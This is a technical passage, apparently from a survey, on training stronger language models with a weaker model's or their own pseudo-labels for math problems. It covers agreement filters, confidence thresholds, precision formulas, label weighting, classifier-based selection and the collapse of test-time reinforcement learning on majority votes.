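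The comparison is confounded, though, because the two versions can draw on different questions. If all ten of the student's samples agree, none can serve as the rejected solution, so pairs made only from its own samples must come from questions with agreement between 0.6 and 0.9. The version with the teacher's solutions can also use questions with unanimous samples when the teacher's answer differs, and pseudo-labels for those questions are probably more reliable. The experiment also covers only one teacher, one dataset and one training method, so it doesn't show that training on a model's own consensus never helps.

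Yang and colleagues report neither the accuracy of the labels that passed the 0.6 threshold nor the student's calibration. The 88–92% accuracy from Stage I doesn't apply to these labels, because Stage II uses a different filter and a student already trained on weak solutions. A pair can help even if its pseudo-label is wrong. If the teacher answers 15, the student's consensus is 20 and the right answer is 25, training on the pair still teaches the student to avoid the teacher's mistake, though it also reinforces the student's own.

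A test with newer models gave a similar result. Llama3-8b-instruct supervised Llama3-70b on OlympicArena, a set of olympiad problems from several subjects. Fine-tuning on all of the teacher's solutions gave 12.5% accuracy, and the two-stage method gave 15.7%, a difference of ten questions out of 313. Yang and colleagues chose this harder set partly because Llama3-70b could already reach most of its potential on GSM8K and MATH with only a few examples in its prompt.

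### Later filters for weak labels

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used the same training questions with Llama 3 and DeepSeek models, but filtered by agreement among one model's samples. They first kept questions on which the teacher's ten samples mostly agreed, and fine-tuned the student on those. The student then answered the discarded questions, and the researchers added those on which its samples mostly agreed, partly to restore the harder questions that the first filter had removed.

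Llama 3 70B reached 75.2% accuracy on GSM8K when trained on unfiltered weak labels, 80.3% with the teacher's filtered labels, and 81.5% when the student's labels were added. For DeepSeek 67B on MATH, the figures were 16.8%, 21.2% and 21.8%. Most of the gain came from filtering the teacher's answers. Adding the student's labels raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH.

These students matched or beat versions trained on true solutions in several tests. However, Shi and colleagues' teachers were finished chat models that had already been through extensive training beyond the two datasets, an advantage that Yang and colleagues' teachers lacked.

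Another option is to train a classifier to recognize right answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained one on the teacher's internal state, using labeled questions from a different dataset than the one they wanted to filter. Of the answers it selected, 95% were right on MATH with Gemma3-1B as the teacher, and 69% were right on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher.

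The classifier's selection from Omni-MATH also made better training data than a random selection. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME rose from 10.9% to 19.6% with randomly chosen weak labels, 22.0% with the classifier's selection and 22.9% with true labels. Even the randomly chosen weak labels gave most of the improvement that true labels did, although the teacher solved fewer than 5% of the AIME problems.

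Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested cross-model agreement, keeping only questions on which two weak teachers gave the same answer. They tested this only on multiple-choice questions about world knowledge. OLMo2-13B reached 76.7% accuracy with this filter, compared with 74.7% with a random selection. The three largest Qwen3 students did about one point worse with the filter than with random selection. The filter might do better on mathematics questions with free-form answers, where wrong answers match less often.

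## How a confidence threshold changes the training set

Agreement filters did much better on GSM8K than on MATH, partly because fewer of the MATH answers were right before filtering. A simple formula gives the size of this effect.

### Precision from three numbers

Let s be the share of questions whose leading (most common) answer is right. Let r be the share of right leading answers that pass the filter, and w the share of wrong ones that pass. Then

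coverage = s × r + (1 − s) × w

precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × w)

The table shows both for a filter that passes 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Leading answers that are right | Kept with right answers | Kept with wrong answers | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| 50% | 30% | 5% | 35% | 86% |
| 20% | 12% | 8% | 20% | 60% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one:

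odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (r / w)

This filter multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 6, from 4 to 24 on the easy set and from 0.25 to 1.5 on the hard set. To reach 96% precision on the hard set, the filter would have to multiply the odds by 96. If it still passed 60% of the right answers, it could pass only about 0.6% of the wrong ones. Self-consistent errors make that very difficult, because they pass even the strictest agreement threshold.

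The real drop is probably larger because the pass rates also change with difficulty. On a hard question, even a correct leading answer tends to have a smaller share of the samples. If r falls to 30% on the hard set and w stays at 10%, precision is 43%.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, with the original pass rates. The filter keeps 500 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and 86% of the kept answers are right. But hard questions have fallen from half of the set to 29%, and they account for 80 of the 100 wrong labels.

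Without an answer key, a researcher sees only the coverage. If r and w were known from a similar set with answers, coverage would reveal the missing share:

s = (coverage − w) / (r − w)

If coverage is 20%, for example, s is (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1), or 20%. But this works only if the pass rates are the same on both sets, which is doubtful when one set is harder. A sharp drop in coverage on new questions is still a useful warning.

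The same effect appears in real data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a classifier on a weak teacher's internal state and used it to score Qwen3-1.7B's answers to 2,749 problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark that rates the difficulty of each problem. They kept the 416 answers with the highest scores.

| Difficulty rating | Problems | Kept | Kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 (71%) | 80% |
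| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 (31%) | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 (9%) | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 (4%) | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 (2%) | 21% |

The selection's overall precision of 69% comes from the easier problems. Only 10 of the 51 kept answers to problems rated 4 or higher are right. The two easiest groups make up a quarter of the problems but 83% of the selection.

### The examples at the margin

Lowering a confidence threshold adds the examples that just missed it, and those can be far worse than the average suggests. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a model answered each of 100 items by a vote of four samples. The experimenters then ranked the answers by a score that combined seven signals, including agreement and response length. They fitted the score to an answer key, but scored each item with a version fitted to other items.

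| Answers kept | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 47 | 94% |
| Top 75 | 53 | 71% |
| All 100 | 62 | 62% |

Expanding the training set from 50 answers to 75 adds 6 right answers and 19 wrong ones, a precision of 24% for the added examples. The last 25 answers are slightly better, with 9 right. The score is therefore good at finding a reliable half but nearly useless for ranking the rest, despite a good overall AUROC of 0.833.

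The trade-off between precision and coverage also arises in image segmentation. *CoVar* (2026) describes how a low threshold there lets in unreliable pseudo-labels, while a high one leaves too few examples to learn from. The goal is a student that performs well after training, and label precision is only one influence on that.

### How strict a filter should be

Shi and colleagues varied the threshold on the weak teacher's agreement and trained a student at each setting. The teachers were Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek 7B Chat, and the students were Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B. The table shows the performance gap recovered (PGR).

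| Agreement threshold | Llama 3, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 7% | 51% | 66% |
| 30% | 82% | 74% | 120% |
| 40% | 85% | 83% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 78% | 76% |
| 60% | 95% | 81% | 54% |
| 70% | 99% | 83% | 61% |
| 80% | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| 90% | 96% | 73% | 7% |
| 100% | 60% | 70% | – |

The labels became more accurate as the threshold rose, but beyond some point the students trained on them got worse. On GSM8K, a threshold of 70% worked best for both students. On MATH, the same threshold did slightly worse than no filter, and a threshold of 90% removed nearly all the benefit of training on weak labels.

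The best MATH student came from the loosest threshold, which required only three matching answers out of ten. The DeepSeek teacher solves 48% of the GSM8K test but only 11% of the MATH test, so by the precision formula its MATH labels need much stricter filtering to reach the same precision. Strict filtering must therefore remove something that is worth more to the student than the extra precision.

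Shi and colleagues report that raising the confidence threshold left a training set with easier and less varied problems. MATH rates its problems from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and the average rating of the kept problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as the threshold rose. The share of problems on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. A student model trained on such a set gets little practice with the harder problems and rarer topics in the test.

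This explanation is plausible, but a stricter threshold also leaves fewer examples. Shi and colleagues did not compare training sets of equal size, so their results can't separate the effect of losing hard questions from the effect of having less data.

Small differences between thresholds also mean little. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the gap between teacher and ceiling is 5.56 percentage points, or about 73 test questions. The students at thresholds from 60% to 90% differed by at most three correct answers. The student trained only on questions where all ten samples agreed answered 26 fewer questions correctly than the student at the 90% threshold, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

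### Relabeling the discarded questions

Shi and colleagues first train a student on the teacher's filtered labels. In the second stage, that student relabels the discarded questions, and they add only those on which its own answers agree enough to pass a filter. They then train a fresh copy of the original student on both sets.

The second stage raises s in the formula. Suppose the teacher's leading answer is right on 20% of the hard questions and the trained student's on 50%. If the filter passes 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, precision rises from 60% to 86%, and the filter keeps 35% of the hard questions instead of 20%.

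For Llama 3 on GSM8K, PGR was 7% without a filter, 99% after the first stage and 121% after the second. The final student answered 15 more test questions correctly than a copy trained on true solutions. However, the 121% comes from the best of 16 threshold combinations, selected by test results, and the average over all 16 was 104%. The stronger evidence is that each of the 16 improved on the first-stage student it started from. With DeepSeek on GSM8K, 12 of 16 did.

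The second filter is essential because hard questions help only when enough of their labels are right. When Shi and colleagues added the student's answers to all the discarded questions, accuracy for Llama 3 on GSM8K stayed the same at one first-stage threshold and fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points at the other three. With the filter, it rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points at all four.

The main results used 500 MATH test problems, on which DeepSeek's first-stage student at the 30% threshold had a PGR of 120%. On 5,000 problems its PGR was 99%, so it no longer appeared to do better than training on true solutions. The larger test showed more benefit from adding a second stage, also at 30%, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 21.3%, compared with a gain of 0.2 points on the smaller test. The second stage also recovered much of the accuracy lost when the first threshold was too strict. Starting from the 50%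 threshold, it raised accuracy from 16.8% to as much as 20.5%.

A third round helped less. Shi and colleagues had the improved DeepSeek student answer the questions that were still missing, and tried three thresholds on each of the two datasets. On each dataset, only one threshold beat the second-stage result.

This method can't repair two kinds of question. If the teacher repeats a wrong answer often enough to pass the first filter, the student never relabels the question, and the wrong label stays in the training set. The student may also have learned the teacher's error, so it can confidently give the same wrong answer to a question the teacher was unsure about.

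The other obstacle is that many discarded questions are too hard for the model. *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) also used agreement to separate questions the model was confident about from those it was uncertain about. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was 18.5% on the 13 AIME 2025 problems it was most uncertain about. Instructions distilled from earlier AIME problems with known answers raised this to 36.9% without changing the model. Relabeling such questions makes sense only after the model has improved or received help, and even then most of the new labels may be wrong.

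### Weighting labels instead of discarding them

A confidence threshold gives an answer just above it full weight in training and discards one just below it. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) compares a filter with a method that keeps every label but gives some less weight. In both methods, the teacher first answers several rewordings of each question.

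Their filter calculates the entropy of the answers,

−Σ p(a) × log p(a), summed over the different answers a

where p(a) is the share of responses that give answer a. Entropy is 0 if all the answers match and rises as they spread out. The filter keeps the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. The alternative multiplies each solution's training loss by the weight

exp(p(a) / 0.2) / Σ exp(p(b) / 0.2), summed over the different answers b

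In the roommates problem, suppose six of ten solutions end in the right answer, 25, and the other four end in 15. Each right solution gets a weight of 0.73 and each wrong one 0.27, so the right solutions have 80% of the total weight instead of 60%. If all ten end in 15, each gets a weight of 1, so this method protects against self-consistent errors no better than a threshold does.

With Llama2-7B as the teacher, filtering and weighting were within half a percentage point of each other on GSM8K for all three students. With Mistral-7B teaching Llama3-8B, weighting did better. The student's accuracy was 9.2% with unfiltered labels, 10.5% with the filter and 12.4% with weights, so only the weighted student beat its teacher, which scored 11.6%. These accuracies are low because the prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, which kept the model from working through the problem first. They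 are weak evidence of how weighting would affect training on worked solutions.

### Comparing filters by what students learn

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared several filters using the same number of training examples for each, so that differences in training set size wouldn't affect the results. For each filter, they used reinforcement learning to train a student on the highest-scoring Omni-MATH labels. The student wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when its final answer matched the label, so it never copied the teacher's reasoning. They then tested each student on AIME problems.

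They report recovery, which differs from PGR in its starting point:

recovery = (trained student − untrained student) / (student trained on true labels − untrained student)

PGR starts from the teacher's score instead. The untrained Qwen3-4B solves 10.9% of the AIME problems and its teacher solves 4.3%, so without any training, recovery is 0 but PGR would be 36%.

The table shows accuracy, with recovery in brackets. The first two students learned from Qwen3-1.7B. The third learned from Gemma3-1B and was trained and tested on MATH problems.

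| Labels chosen by | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.9% | 18.9% | 45.8% |
| No filter | 19.6% (72.5%) | 26.0% (83.5%) | 43.0% (−47.0%) |
| Average log-probability | 20.7% (81.7%) | 25.6% (78.8%) | 41.3% (−74.5%) |
| Verbalized confidence | 18.7% (65.0%) | 25.9% (82.4%) | 44.2% (−25.5%) |
| Classifier | 22.0% (92.5%) | 26.6% (91.0%) | 51.1% (92.2%) |
| True labels | 22.9% | 27.4% | 51.7% |

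The classifier did best in all three cases, while the two confidence scores were unreliable. Filtering by log-probability helped the 4B student and slightly harmed the 8B one. Across all four pairs of Qwen3 models in the study, log-probability did better than the unfiltered labels twice and worse twice. Verbalized confidence did worse every time, usually by a small margin.

For the Qwen3-8B student, the filters differ by at most one point, and the significance tests compare the classifier only with true labels. For the unfiltered labels, the experimenters used an answer key to measure accuracy at each difficulty level and used that accuracy to decide how many problems to draw from each, which probably favored easier ones. That makes the unfiltered baseline stronger than one a researcher without a key could build.

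The Llama result is more informative because earlier research found that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards have little to do with correctness, and that Llama models are much less prone to this. Unfiltered labels and both confidence filters lowered the Llama student's accuracy, and only the classifier raised it. The student began only about two points ahead of its teacher, so wrong labels may have harmed it more than they would have with a larger gap.

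This comparison doesn't include agreement among the teacher's samples, so the results don't show whether the classifier would beat the filter that Shi and colleagues used.

Unlike the confidence scores, the classifier needs labeled questions, which came from MATH for the Qwen3 students and from GSM8K for the Llama student. In tests on chess puzzles, its AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labeled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A classifier trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, so the labeled questions have to be similar to the ones the classifier will be used on.

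A much larger model can also filter the labels. When Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, selected the labels, the 4B student reached 23.3%, slightly above its result with true labels. But someone with access to a 72-billion-parameter math model no longer depends on the weak teacher.

### Whether easier questions help

The classifier's selection from Omni-MATH was heavily skewed towards easy problems, yet the students recovered most of the benefit of true labels. This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' explanation for why strict filtering harms students.

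Uzunoğlu and colleagues used chess puzzles, which have numerical ratings, to test the effect of difficulty. The weak teacher was Qwen3-0.6B. They compared three training sets of 50,000 puzzles each: a random sample, a random sample with the same mix of ratings as the classifier's selection, and that selection.

| Student | Random puzzles | Random, with the classifier's difficulty mix | Classifier's selection |
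|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% |

Easier puzzles helped the two smaller students and slightly harmed the two larger ones. For the 1.7B student, the easier mix accounts for about four fifths of the classifier's advantage. Some of that may come from better labels, because a weak teacher presumably gets more of the easy puzzles right. However, Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the accuracy of the two random sets as comparable.

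The result for larger students supports Shi and colleagues, whose students had 67 and 70 billion parameters. In the chess experiment, the larger students lost accuracy on easier material even though the number of examples stayed the same. So losing hard questions can reduce accuracy by itself, which the threshold experiments could not establish.

The classifier's selection still beat random puzzles at every size. About 95% of its labels were right, while the teacher solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, so very few of the random labels could have been right. For the 8B and 14B students, the gain from cleaner labels was larger than the loss from easier puzzles. With a better teacher, selection would improve the labels less, and the loss from easier puzzles could exceed the gain.

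The training method may matter too. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the student copied complete solutions, so it could learn a new method from a hard problem it could not solve. In the Omni-MATH experiment, the student learned from rewards for its own attempts, and a student trained this way learns almost nothing from a problem it never solves. Losing the hardest problems may therefore do less harm when the student learns from rewards. No experiment here compares the two training methods on the same selection of problems.

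### Setting a threshold with checked answers

Shi and colleagues found the best thresholds by comparing test results and leave automatic selection to future work. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest checking a sample of labels from the questions to be filtered. If n of the checked labels pass a given threshold and a share e of those are wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among passing labels is no higher than

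e + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The researcher picks the lowest threshold that keeps this bound below a chosen limit. On chess, with 3,000 checked puzzles, a limit of 10% and δ = 0.1, the threshold kept 16.1% of the remaining puzzles, and the actual error rate was below 10%.

The guarantee covers only one threshold chosen in advance. Searching through thousands makes it more likely that one will show a low error rate by chance. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues corrected for this, the lowest bound was 15.1%, so no threshold met the limit. They suggest trying fewer thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one half of the checked labels and testing it on the other.

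The method requires checking many labels when the questions are hard. Even if every checked label that passes is right, at least 116 must pass before the bound falls below 10%. At the chess filter's pass rate, a researcher would have to check about 720 labels to get that many. In the Omni-MATH selection, only about 3% of the problems rated 4 or higher passed, and at that rate the researcher would have to check roughly 4,200.

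## Repeated training on the model's own consensus

In the experiments so far, a model labeled its questions once or a few times. Reinforcement learning can repeat the labeling at every training step. The model answers a batch of questions several times, and its most common answer to each question becomes the label. Training makes those answers more likely, and the updated model then labels the next batch. Each pass tends to raise agreement among the model's answers whether or not they are right, so agreement measured after many passes partly reflects the training.

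The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. TTRL trains a model on its test questions without their answers. For each question, it samples 64 solutions to vote on the answer and trains on 32 of them.

### One update on a false majority

Suppose the model answers the roommates problem ten times and gives 15 six times, the right answer 25 three times, and 20 once. The label is then 15. Solutions that end in 15 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the others for the same question:

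advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

| Answer | Samples | Advantage with the vote as label | Advantage with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | +0.82 | −0.65 |
| 25 | 3 | −1.22 | +1.53 |
| 20 | 1 | −1.22 | −0.65 |

The vote reverses the push on nine of the ten solutions. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how far one round could go. If the majority answer has a share p of the model's probability, the most that training on a fixed label can raise it to is

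p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls the penalty for moving away from the old model. With β = 1, the share of the answer 15 could rise from 60% to 80%, then to 92% and 97% in the next two rounds, while the share of 25 falls from 30% to 2%. A real update covers only part of that distance. But even at 80%, the wrong answer would nearly always pass the earlier filter of 6 matching samples out of 10.

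He and colleagues also state a theorem that the share of the initial majority answer converges to 1. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. But the share could meet both conditions and still level off below 1, so the theorem is better read as describing where repeated training leads if nothing interrupts it.

### Right rewards from a wrong label

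A wrong label can still give most solutions the right reward. Take the scattered error from earlier, where 15 appears three times, 25 and 20 twice each, and 10, 30 and 35 once each. The label is again 15, so three wrong solutions get a 1 they don't deserve and the two right ones get a 0. The other five are wrong and get 0, which is what an answer key would have given them. When the label is wrong,

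share of right rewards = 1 − share of the label − share of the right answer

That is 50% here and 10% in the first example. If all ten samples give the answer 15, every reward is wrong, but every advantage is 0, so the question contributes nothing to the GRPO update and the error remains.

Zuo and colleagues call these cases lucky hits and count them in the method's favor. But the share of correct rewards makes the method look better than it is, because when the consensus is wrong, every solution that gets a positive reward ends in the wrong answer.

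### Gains followed by collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes as labels and once with true answers. They tested both versions on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with 32 solutions per problem. Early in training, the majority-vote version matched or beat the other. Later, its majority-vote reward kept rising, while its test accuracy and the share of its rewards that matched those based on the true answers both fell.

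Changing the training settings mostly affected when the collapse happened. When He and colleagues varied the temperature, the number of samples, the size of each update and the penalty for moving away from the original model, nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable combination, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Rewarding the total probability of a solution led to very short responses, and rewarding low token entropy led to repetitive ones. Performance declined most slowly when the reward was self-certainty or majority voting.

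Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had already reported gains followed by collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives final accuracies on MATH-500, read approximately from charts. Training on votes took Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 43% to 78.5%, about the same as training on true answers (78%). It took Qwen3-14B-Base from 52% to 71%, compared with 86.5% for training on true answers. Because these scores are from the last step, they don't show Qwen3-14B-Base's peak accuracy during training.

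Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, tracked agreement and accuracy while training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. Agreement rose much faster when the model was trained on majority votes than when it was trained on true labels. Soon after agreement reached its ceiling, at around step 125, accuracy leveled off too. The table shows accuracy on the same test for all five models.

| Model | Before training | Majority votes | True labels |
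|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.6% | 25.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.8% | 7.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5% | 33.0% | 34.1% |

Training on majority-vote answers tripled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, so its performance plateaued rather than collapsed. The 40-point gap between voting and true labels overstates the disadvantage of voting, because the models trained on the test questions and a model that sees the true answers can simply learn them.

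The large gain for Qwen3-8B is doubtful for another reason. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that the same model was right 48% of the time on AIME 2024, so the starting score of 1.5% probably reflects the prompt or the answer format. Much of the improvement may therefore come from ability the model already had.

Yang, Xia and colleagues attributed the plateau to the reward for consistency and added a penalty for questions whose samples contain very few different answers. The penalty raised average accuracy across three tests by 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on the model, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by one point. Discouraging agreement therefore does little to make the labels correct.

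### What predicts a collapse

According to He and colleagues, how long this training works depends mainly on how well the model's confidence matches correctness beforehand. They trained seven models on their own majority votes and recorded the step at which the share of correct rewards fell below 1%. Three models reached that point within 22 steps, and the other four lasted between 112 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers.

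He and colleagues recommend this collapse step as a quick test that needs no answer key. But calculating it does require a key, because they define a right reward as one that matches the reward from the true answer. Without a key, a researcher would see only the majority-vote reward, which keeps rising.

Collapse also depended on the number of training questions. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 600 training steps, runs on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The smaller runs changed the model less overall. He et al. suggest that a model trained on few questions memorizes their answers without changing how it treats other questions, which would make training on a small test set relatively safe.

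Another experiment used 32 questions chosen so that almost every majority answer was wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the labels were right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. Qwen models can benefit from rewards unrelated to correctness, so the improvement may depend more on the model than on the labels. Still, the result shows that a wrong label on one question need not harm the answers to others.

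During the collapse, errors must also have spread between questions. If training only strengthened the initial majority answer to each question, the questions that started with a correct majority would keep it, and their rewards would stay correct. A fall below 1% means that nearly all of those questions ended up with wrong answers too. The theorem rules out this spread because it assumes that each question's majority answer is fixed.

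### The case that wrong labels cancel out

Wilson and colleagues argue that a wrong label does little damage unless many wrong labels push the model the same way. Each question in a batch contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the model's parameters, and training applies the sum. The argument has these premises:

- All questions share the same parameters, so a question's own label hardly affects how the model's answer to it changes.
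- True labels push in partly the same direction on different questions, because good reasoning on one problem helps with others.
- The errors in majority-vote labels are specific to each question and push in unrelated directions.

In a large batch, the common push then grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the errors partly cancel and grow only with its square root. Wilson and colleagues measure the remaining error as R, the size of the sideways part of the update relative to the true-label update:

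R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

B is the number of questions, and ε is the share whose majority answer is wrong. The errors have typical size s_e and coherence ρ_e, and the true gradients have typical size s_g and coherence ρ_g. Coherence is how much the errors, or the true gradients, point the same way across questions.

Suppose half of the labels are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to one measured value. The table shows how far the errors turn the update away from the true direction, assuming they don't shrink the update's useful part.

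| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as coherent as the signal (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
| 25,600 | 2° | 27° |

A larger batch removes unrelated errors and barely affects shared ones.

To test the premises, Wilson and colleagues computed gradients for five Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, each of which answered every mathematics problem 16 times. They compared the directions of updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two updates computed from true labels on different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, and majority-vote updates agreed with true-label updates almost as well. After they corrected for the limited number of questions, the cosine between majority-vote and true-label updates was 1 within the margin of error for every model.

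The first premise also held. In the three models tested with a batch of 64 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions that had both right and wrong samples. The majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of these questions, because the effect of the other questions in the batch outweighed that of the wrong label.

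The most direct test changed the pattern of wrong rewards but kept their number the same. Wilson and colleagues took true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and reversed some of them, either at random or by a rule that penalized the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones.

| Wrong rewards | Cosine, random errors | Cosine, errors that follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
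| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of responses and had a cosine of 0.997. The corrected cosine is an estimate and can slightly exceed 1. With 31% of rewards wrong according to the rule, training would move the model away from the right answers.

Training also improved the model's answers to new questions. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer changed from wrong to right on 13 of 66 hardest-level MATH-500 problems (20%, compared with about 7% from redrawing the samples). It changed from right to wrong on only 3 of 68. Training couldn't have had this effect if each question only strengthened its own majority answer.

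### Where the argument stops

Training on true labels still produced a better model. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. The gap was much smaller for single samples, where accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 points with true labels. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give the answer it would have reached by voting in a single attempt, which is useful but adds little to the accuracy of the vote. Doubling the batch size did not clearly close the gap.

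One reason may be that the errors are slightly related from step to step. Over nine steps, the cosine between errors at different steps averaged 0.03, far below the 0.40 for true gradients but enough to make the total error grow a little faster than it would if the errors were unrelated.

The measurements also leave out questions on which the samples are all wrong or all right, because true labels produce no update there, although majority votes often do. Including those questions for Qwen3-4B-Base left the corrected cosine at about 1 but raised R in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75. Hard training sets contain many questions the model never gets right, so training on them would require larger batches to cancel the errors.

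These results conflict less with the collapse experiments than they seem to. Wilson and colleagues trained one model for 26 steps and report results up to step 20, well within the period when He and colleagues also saw gains. Batch size may matter too. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common signal overtakes the question-specific part of the gradients at a batch size of about 43 questions. He and colleagues used batches of 32, smaller than that, when they tested dataset size with the same model. The harm from wrong labels can thus be nearly zero at each early step and still add up over hundreds of steps, especially once the model has begun to favor one kind of answer regardless of the question.

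### Errors copied from one weak teacher

None of the five models had learned from a weaker model's labels, so it is not known whether a student trained that way would meet the third premise. There is reason to doubt it, because a teacher that habitually overlooks words like "twice" makes the same mistake on many questions. If the student has copied the habit, its wrong majority answers would all push it towards ignoring such words, much like the rule based on length. A teacher's occasional multiplication errors would push in unrelated directions and should mostly cancel.

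The first round of weak-label fine-tuning is probably more likely to pass on habitual errors than occasional slips. If so, the errors that remain in the student's own consensus would be coherent. This is an inference that a researcher with an answer key could test by measuring how coherent the student's label errors are before and after that training.

The nearest evidence comes from labels from a fixed model. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current model's majority answers with those of the original model. The two sets of labels were almost equally accurate (35% and 33% right), but the original model's labels produced only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for the current model's. By the reported figures, they also turned the update about 25° away from the true direction, compared with 14°. However, the fixed model was an earlier copy of the same model,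 and most of the loss came from a weaker update rather than a misdirected one.

### Errors that more samples can't fix

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, are less optimistic. They split the chance of a wrong label into two causes. Either the model's most probable answer is wrong, or it is right and the sample happens to favor another. For questions with two possible answers,

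P(wrong label) = b + (1 − 2b) × v

where b is 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and v is the chance that the sampled majority differs from the most probable answer. More samples make v smaller, which, as in the earlier voting examples, helps only if b is 0.

They use this to bound the error of a model trained on such labels with a method like DPO. One term in the bound is the share of questions whose most probable answer is wrong, and neither more samples nor more questions reduce it. Wilson and colleagues would accept that those labels are wrong, but they claim that the resulting updates can still move the model in the right direction. A worst-case bound doesn't contradict that claim. It does, however, describe what happens if a model learns its labels faithfully, which becomes more likely with repeated training on the same questions.

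Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that identifying a confident wrong majority generally requires outside information, and they design their method only for the sampling error. Where the vote is split, the method gives more weight to preference pairs that the current model already ranks in the same order as the labels, which makes the updates more cautious. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

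### Abstaining when the vote is split

GRPO makes split votes riskier. If a share f of the samples matches the label, each of them gets an advantage of

√((1 − f) / f)

which is 2 when f is 20% and 0.5 when it is 80%. Summed over all the matching samples, the push is the same in both cases, so a weak plurality moves the model as hard as a strong majority.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, therefore accept an answer as a label only if its share of the sampled answers is at least 37.5% and it leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Their method also penalizes answers that have a share below 12.5% and come from solutions with above-average token entropy. When answers are scattered, a rare answer is very likely to be wrong, so these negative labels are much easier to get right than a positive one.

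The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B with 32 samples per question.

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| Plain majority vote | 2.6% | 39.4% |
| Full method | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| Without abstaining | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| Without penalties for rare answers | 1.2% | 37.7% |

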